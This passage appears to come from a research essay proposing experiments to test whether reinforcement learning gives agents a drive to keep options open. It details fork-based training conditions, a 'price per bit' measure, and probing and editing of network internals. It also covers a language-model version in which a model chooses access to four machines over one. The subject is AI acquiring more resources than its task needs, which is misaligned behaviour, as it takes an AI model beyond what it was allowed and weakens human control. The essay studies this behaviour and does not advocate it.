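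With those precautions, a lasting excess would be evidence that training had given the agent a tendency to enter states with more options than its tasks required. Measuring how much task reward the agent would give up for those extra options would require a separate test in which gaining options reduces reward.

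## Which experiments could connect the two?

Nobody has trained two versions of the same network, one on ordinary tasks and one on an empowerment bonus, and compared how much task reward each gives up to keep options open. The experiment proposed below would do this, using the fork because its options are easy to count.

### Four ways to train one network

All the agents would have the same network, learning algorithm and number of training steps, and would learn in many versions of the fork. The hall would change sides, its door would change colour and the number of rooms behind it would vary, so that only the number of options reliably marks it out. The conditions differ only in the reward:

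1. One task: each agent has a single target room throughout training.
2. Many tasks: each episode has a new target.
3. Many tasks plus a bonus: the agent also earns β for each bit of empowerment in the states it enters.
4. The bonus alone.

The many-task agents test the inference. Comparing them with the one-task agents shows how much of any preference comes from visiting halls and how much from having varied tasks. For a fair comparison, targets should be spread across the one-task agents in the same proportions as across the many-task episodes. If 80% of the episodes have a target in the hall, so should 80% of the one-task agents.

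Agents trained on tasks plus a bonus for keeping options open provide a calibration, because the designers know in advance how much task reward these agents should give up to keep their options open. Agents trained on the bonus alone show how the network behaves when no task competes with keeping options open.

The many-task agents would differ in the number of tasks (say 2, 5 or 50), when they learn their task (before the fork, after it or never), and whether the targets favour the hall or the dead end. That makes 18 versions, or 21 with the other three conditions. Training ten agents of each kind would take 210 runs, which is feasible in a grid world. Ten agents are much more informative than ten thousand episodes from one, since a trained agent tends to go the same way every time. If nothing favoured the hall, all ten would choose it only about once in a thousand experiments.

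### What Craftax already supplies

Existing studies in Craftax-Classic come close to two of the four conditions. Ji and colleagues trained agents on empowerment alone and have released their code. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) describes an agent trained on the game's own reward. The agent received a reward of 1 the first time it unlocked each of the 22 achievements in an episode, and gained or lost 0.1 when its health changed. This resembles the one-task condition because the reward function never changes.

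After 10 billion steps, the agent could unlock nearly every achievement, but it ended 69% of 10,000 test episodes by walking into lava. Dying in lava carries no penalty, while starving subtracts 0.1 from the reward for each point of health lost. Just before the agent entered the lava, its food, water or energy was almost always at 2 or below, so it was about to lose health. If it lost a point now and regained it 50 steps later, the discounted reward with γ = 0.99 would be −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ −0.04, so an agent with nothing else to gain does better by dying.

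An agent seeking empowerment has the opposite incentive, since death removes all its options. The task-trained agent probably gave up its options too early, even by the standard of task reward. Of the episodes in which it hadn't found a diamond, it ended 64% in lava, although a diamond would have earned another point. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, that agent stopped ending episodes in lava and also collected diamonds and ate plants more often.

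These results come from one training run of each kind, and the reward for health makes survival part of the task. Still, they show why the experiment needs to allow for agents that avoid options as well as agents that seek them. The experiment still needs Craftax agents trained on many separate tasks, with and without an empowerment bonus.

### Measuring the price of a bit

To measure a drive, the experimenters need a choice in which extra options bring no task reward. They could put signs at the fork showing the reward in every room. Each room in the hall gives a reward of 1, and L gives 1 + p, where p is a bonus for going left. A corridor with one door in front of L makes both routes two steps long. The agent knows all the rewards before it chooses, so having four doors to choose from later doesn't help it earn more.

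When γ is 1, an agent that maximizes only task reward goes left for any p above 0. An agent with a bonus of β per bit earns an extra 2β by entering the hall, so it goes left only when p exceeds 2β.

An agent might also favour the hall's side for reasons that have nothing to do with options. The experimenters should therefore start with three of the hall's four doors locked and raise p until the agent switches to the left. They then unlock the doors and find the new switching point. The price is

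price per bit = (p₄ − p₁) / log₂ 4

where p₁ and p₄ are the switching points with one and four open doors. If the agent switches at 0.03 with one door open and at 0.23 with four, it gives up 0.1 of task reward per bit.

Testing the agent in halls of different sizes would help show what it values. With 16 doors instead of 4, an agent trained with the bonus should accept twice the loss, 4β instead of 2β. If room rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a preference that followed POWER would grow by less than 50%.

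Economists have measured similar prices in people. In *Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023) used each participant's ten choices between lotteries to find two that the participant valued equally. They then measured how much the participant would pay to choose between those two instead of letting someone else choose. Across 1,395 people, the right to choose was worth an average of 4–5% of the value of the decision. About 54% of participants would pay for it, 19% put no value on it, and 27% would pay to avoid choosing. The range of premiums for the agents should also include negative values, where the hall gives more reward than L.

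In *The Control Premium* (2014), Owens, Grossman and Fackler let participants bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's. Given their stated beliefs, participants would have maximised their expected winnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant would give up 8–15% of expected earnings to keep control.

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, ran an experiment even closer to the fork. Participants had 100 clicks to spend in three rooms that paid an average of 3 cents per click, and changing rooms used up a click. In one version, a door shrank whenever the participant was elsewhere and vanished after 15 clicks without a visit. Participants changed rooms an average of 16.7 times in this version and 7.5 times when the doors were permanent. They earned 14% less than they would have by staying in one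 room, compared with 8% less when the doors were permanent.

Participants in that game didn't know what the rooms paid, so some of the switching may have been a sensible way to find out. In a second experiment, Shin and Ariely told some people that all three rooms had the same average payoff, and the threat of losing a door still made them switch more. A later experiment suggested that participants disliked losing options more than they valued flexibility. An agent could have a similar aversion. Experimenters could test this by comparing the agent's choices at a fork where going left permanently closes the hall with its choices at a fork where the hall was never open.

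### What each hypothesis predicts

The test is informative only if the agents understand the signs. In every condition that includes task reward, a small share of training episodes should therefore have signs at the fork and the same number of doors on both sides. The agents can then learn to compare task rewards without having to weigh a small difference in reward against extra options.

The table gives the predictions for a new fork. Each entry shows which way the agents go when both sides give the same reward, followed by the extra reward at which they switch to the left.

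| Training | Instrumental option-keeping only | Option-keeping habit | Option-keeping drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | no shared preference; 0 | less often right than with many tasks; 0 | less often right than with many tasks; closer to 0 |
| Many tasks, targets spread evenly over the rooms | no shared preference; 0 | right; 0 | right; above 0 |
| Many tasks, 60% of targets in L | no shared preference; 0 | left or no preference; 0 | left or no preference; 0 or below |
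| Many tasks plus bonus | right; 2β | right; 2β | right; above 2β |
| Bonus alone | right; never | right; never | right; never |

The columns are hypotheses about what task reward produces, so their predictions are the same for agents trained on the bonus alone. Those agents have never earned task reward, so they haven't learned what the signs mean, and they go right however much reward L gives. The predictions for agents with both rewards assume that they have practiced enough with different premiums to learn how the bonus compares with task reward. If these agents don't switch near 2β, the training or the measurement is faulty.

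A habit and purely instrumental behaviour share the same switching point, so only the choice at equal reward separates them. A weak drive is harder to separate from a habit, because an agent may not notice a small difference in reward. The experimenters can check this by offering two single rooms with slightly different rewards. If an agent reliably picks the better room when they differ by 0.02, but stays with the hall until L gives 0.10 more, the extra 0.08 is hard to attribute to a failure to notice the difference. If it ignores a difference of 0.02 between the single rooms, then staying with the hall when L gives 0.02 more is not evidence of a drive.

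When agents learn their task should matter too. If they learn it only after the first door and the targets are spread evenly, going right is always best in training, so nothing teaches them when to stop. The habit of going right should be strongest in these agents. It should be absent in agents that never learn their task, because both doors give them the same average reward. If those agents also went right, the cause would have to be something other than task reward, such as the network's design.

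A habit that came from varied tasks should also appear more reliably in agents trained on 50 tasks than in agents trained on 2. If the habit depended only on how often the target was in a hall, the number of tasks would make little difference.

### Unfamiliar places and further training

An agent that prefers halls might have learned something narrower than a preference for options, such as a liking for rows of doors. The experimenters should repeat the test in places where options come from something else. One chest could hold a key that opens four boxes and another a key that opens one, with signs stating that every box gives the same reward. An agent that had only learned about doors would have no reason to prefer the first key. If the agent did prefer that key, and preferred it less when three of the four boxes were already open, this would be good evidence that it was tracking options.

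The next step is to train the agents further with premiums for going left, and to measure at intervals how large a premium is needed to make them go left. Each agent would keep its original reward. For agents trained only on tasks, this training works against any preference for the hall, but the correction can be slow. Under the policy-gradient rule, if an agent goes right 95% of the time, the push toward going left is 0.95 × 0.05 × p, where p is the premium. That is about 0.005 for a premium of 0.1 and 0.024 for a premium of 0.5. At a small premium, a preference might last thousands of episodes because the push is weak, much as over-collecting keys persisted when only a small share of mazes penalized it.

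A second preference, unrelated to options, would provide a comparison. A separate set of agents could be trained with the same number of rooms on both sides of the fork and 80% of the targets behind a blue door. These agents should learn to favour blue. If they give up as much reward for blue doors as the other agents do for halls, and the preference lasts as long, then training has made the agents favour whatever used to accompany success, and options have no special status. The inference would have stronger support if the preference for options spread further to new environments or lasted longer.

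### Looking inside the network

If training on many tasks creates a general preference for options, the network needs some internal feature that tracks them. The agents trained on the bonus alone suggest what to look for. Experimenters would train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to predict how many rooms each door leads to. They would fit a separate probe to each network, because two networks can store the same information in different places. They would also fit probes to an untrained network and to the raw input, to check that the information comes from training.

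A successful probe would not be enough, because any agent that can find its way to a room in the hall may need to represent the doors, whether or not it prefers having many of them. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a clear gap between what three language models represented and what they did. They trained probes to predict the best action in a small grid maze and in a simulated online shop. In 34–58% of the situations tested in the maze and 40–44% of those in the shop, the models chose a worse action even though the probe could read the better one from their activity.

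The experimenters therefore need to change the feature and see whether the agent's choice changes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their probes could read from the network's activity where the agent would walk and where it would push each box. They then added the probes' vectors to that activity in 400 levels that offered a short and a long route, 200 for walking and 200 for pushing a box. By default, the agent took the short route. With edits to the last layer, it solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the box levels. With random edits of a similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

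This is the best available evidence that the internal test is feasible, since the edits led the agent to choose something worse for its task. However, the edits changed its plan for a particular route. A feature representing the number of options is more abstract, and researchers may not find it in a single place.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent with something closer to a habit. It had learned to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze, and when the cheese was elsewhere, it sometimes went to the corner anyway. The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese. They replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's preferred move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze,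 and in 11% when it was in the same place. Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations could send the agent to a new part of the maze. But moving the real cheese steered the agent better than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

Some networks make this kind of test easier by design. The agent in *Prism* (2026) assigns each situation to a concept before it acts, and overriding the concept changed its action in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. Results vary in ordinary networks. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that most of its probes had little causal effect, although one for the directions of boxes had a strong effect. The paper suggests that some edits may have failed because they changed only one square and left contradictory information about the others. Similarly, an edit to the number of options may have to change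 every part of the network that represents that number.

Luo and colleagues also found that changing a model's activity along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects. Learning the change from matched examples, such as two mazes that differ only in whether one square is blocked, worked better. They used these learned edits to favour the action that the probe rated best, which raised one model's success rate in the maze from 14% to 30%. For the fork, the matched examples could be scenes that differ only in whether three of the hall's doors are locked.

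Suppose such an edit makes the network represent the corridor to L as having four doors. The agent trained with tasks and a bonus should then lose its reason to prefer the hall and switch at a premium near 0 instead of 2β. If the many-task agent has a drive based on a similar feature, its switching point should fall in the same way. If the edit changes only the agent's choice when the rewards are equal, the agent has a habit. If the edit matters only when the signs are blank and having options might still help, the agent is using the feature instrumentally.

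Experimenters could start with a simpler check of the critic. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories from early and late in an episode and left everything else unchanged. The late inventory, which usually contains more tools and materials, lowered the critic's estimate of future reward in both scenes for 89% of episode pairs. The critic seems to have used the inventory as a sign of how many achievements were left. Yet an iron pickaxe together with a diamond usually raised the estimate, because the agent needs the pickaxe to collect the diamond. This looks as if the critic values resources as a means to reward, but an agent's choices don't always follow its critic, so experimenters would still have to test the agent's behaviour.

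### Sources of error

Nobody can calculate the number of bits exactly in large environments. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) notes that a reliable lower bound on mutual information needs an exponential number of samples unless the experimenter makes assumptions about the data. Each additional bit roughly doubles the samples required, so a bound that is practical for 10 bits is impractical for 40. Skill-based estimates avoid some of this difficulty but depend on which outcomes the designers count.

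Experimenters can avoid most of this problem by building the choice themselves. Even in a large world like Craftax, they could add a fork with one door on one side and four on the other, and make everything beyond the doors identical. They would then know the difference in options between the two sides without estimating the total.

Differences in competence affect the estimated value per bit as well as the empowerment score. Salge and colleagues note that an agent's estimate of its own empowerment depends on the quality of its model of the world. If an agent has learned to use only two of the hall's four doors, the hall gives it 1 bit of empowerment, not 2. A switching point of 0.2 then implies a value of 0.2 per bit instead of 0.1. Experimenters should therefore test beforehand whether each agent can reach every room on request, and compare agents at points in training where they do this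 equally well.

Options can also still increase task reward in ways that the experimenters overlook. Suppose the signs were wrong in 5% of training episodes. In those episodes, a reward of 1 was in one of the five rooms at random, and the agent found out which after the first door. Going right was then worth 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.03 more than going left, so even an agent that maximizes only task reward should turn down a premium of 0.03 for going left. The experimenters would need to subtract this amount from the premium the agent turns down. Freundt and colleagues made a similar correction for participants whose lotteries weren't quite equal in value. Among reasonably consistent participants, the remaining practical benefit of choosing was worth less than 1% of the decision, too little to explain the 4–5% they would pay.

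Many learning algorithms add a small bonus of their own for acting unpredictably, measured by the entropy of the agent's choices, and some count it as part of the return. In the test, all four rooms in the hall give the same reward, so the agent can choose among them at random without losing any. If the entropy bonus counts toward the return and has a weight of 0.01, it can raise the value of the hall by up to 0.01 × ln 4 ≈ 0.014, equivalent to an empowerment bonus of 0.007 per bit. The algorithm that Naderi and colleagues used applies its entropy bonus at each state separately, so it doesn't directly reward the agent for reaching states with more choices, but it still makes the agent's behaviour more random. The cleanest version of the experiment would leave out such bonuses.

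### From small agents to language models

Pretraining exposes a language model to a great deal of text about money, power and spare keys before it receives any task reward. To find out what the reward adds, the experimenters would start every condition from the same pretrained model and measure how much it will give up to get these things, both before and after reinforcement learning. The change between the two measurements would matter more than the amount itself.

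The fork could become a choice between two ways of doing a software job, one with access to a single machine and the other with access to four identical machines but a slightly lower score. The instructions would state that one machine is enough and can't fail, and the model would have to show that it understood this before choosing. To create the bonus conditions, the designers could reward the model for the number of machines it can use, so they wouldn't need to estimate empowerment from text. They would still need to rule out that the model prefers four machines because it thinks a user would want them.

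An experiment could time its tests as Alparslan and colleagues did, at a series of training checkpoints, but their scores don't measure what the model would give up for resources. They classified 41 of the 76 prompts as having a harmful framing. That framing, together with whether a prompt described a socially good purpose or treated people as obstacles, explained about 15% of the variation in scores. Giving the model a choice between one machine and four during an ordinary job would avoid most of this influence.

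The internal test would need access to the model's weights, so outside researchers couldn't run it on most commercial models. Luo and colleagues ran their internal test on open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Nobody knows whether a preference for options would take the same form in a model of that size as in a small agent at the fork, so the experimenters would have to find the feature again from the model's own choices.
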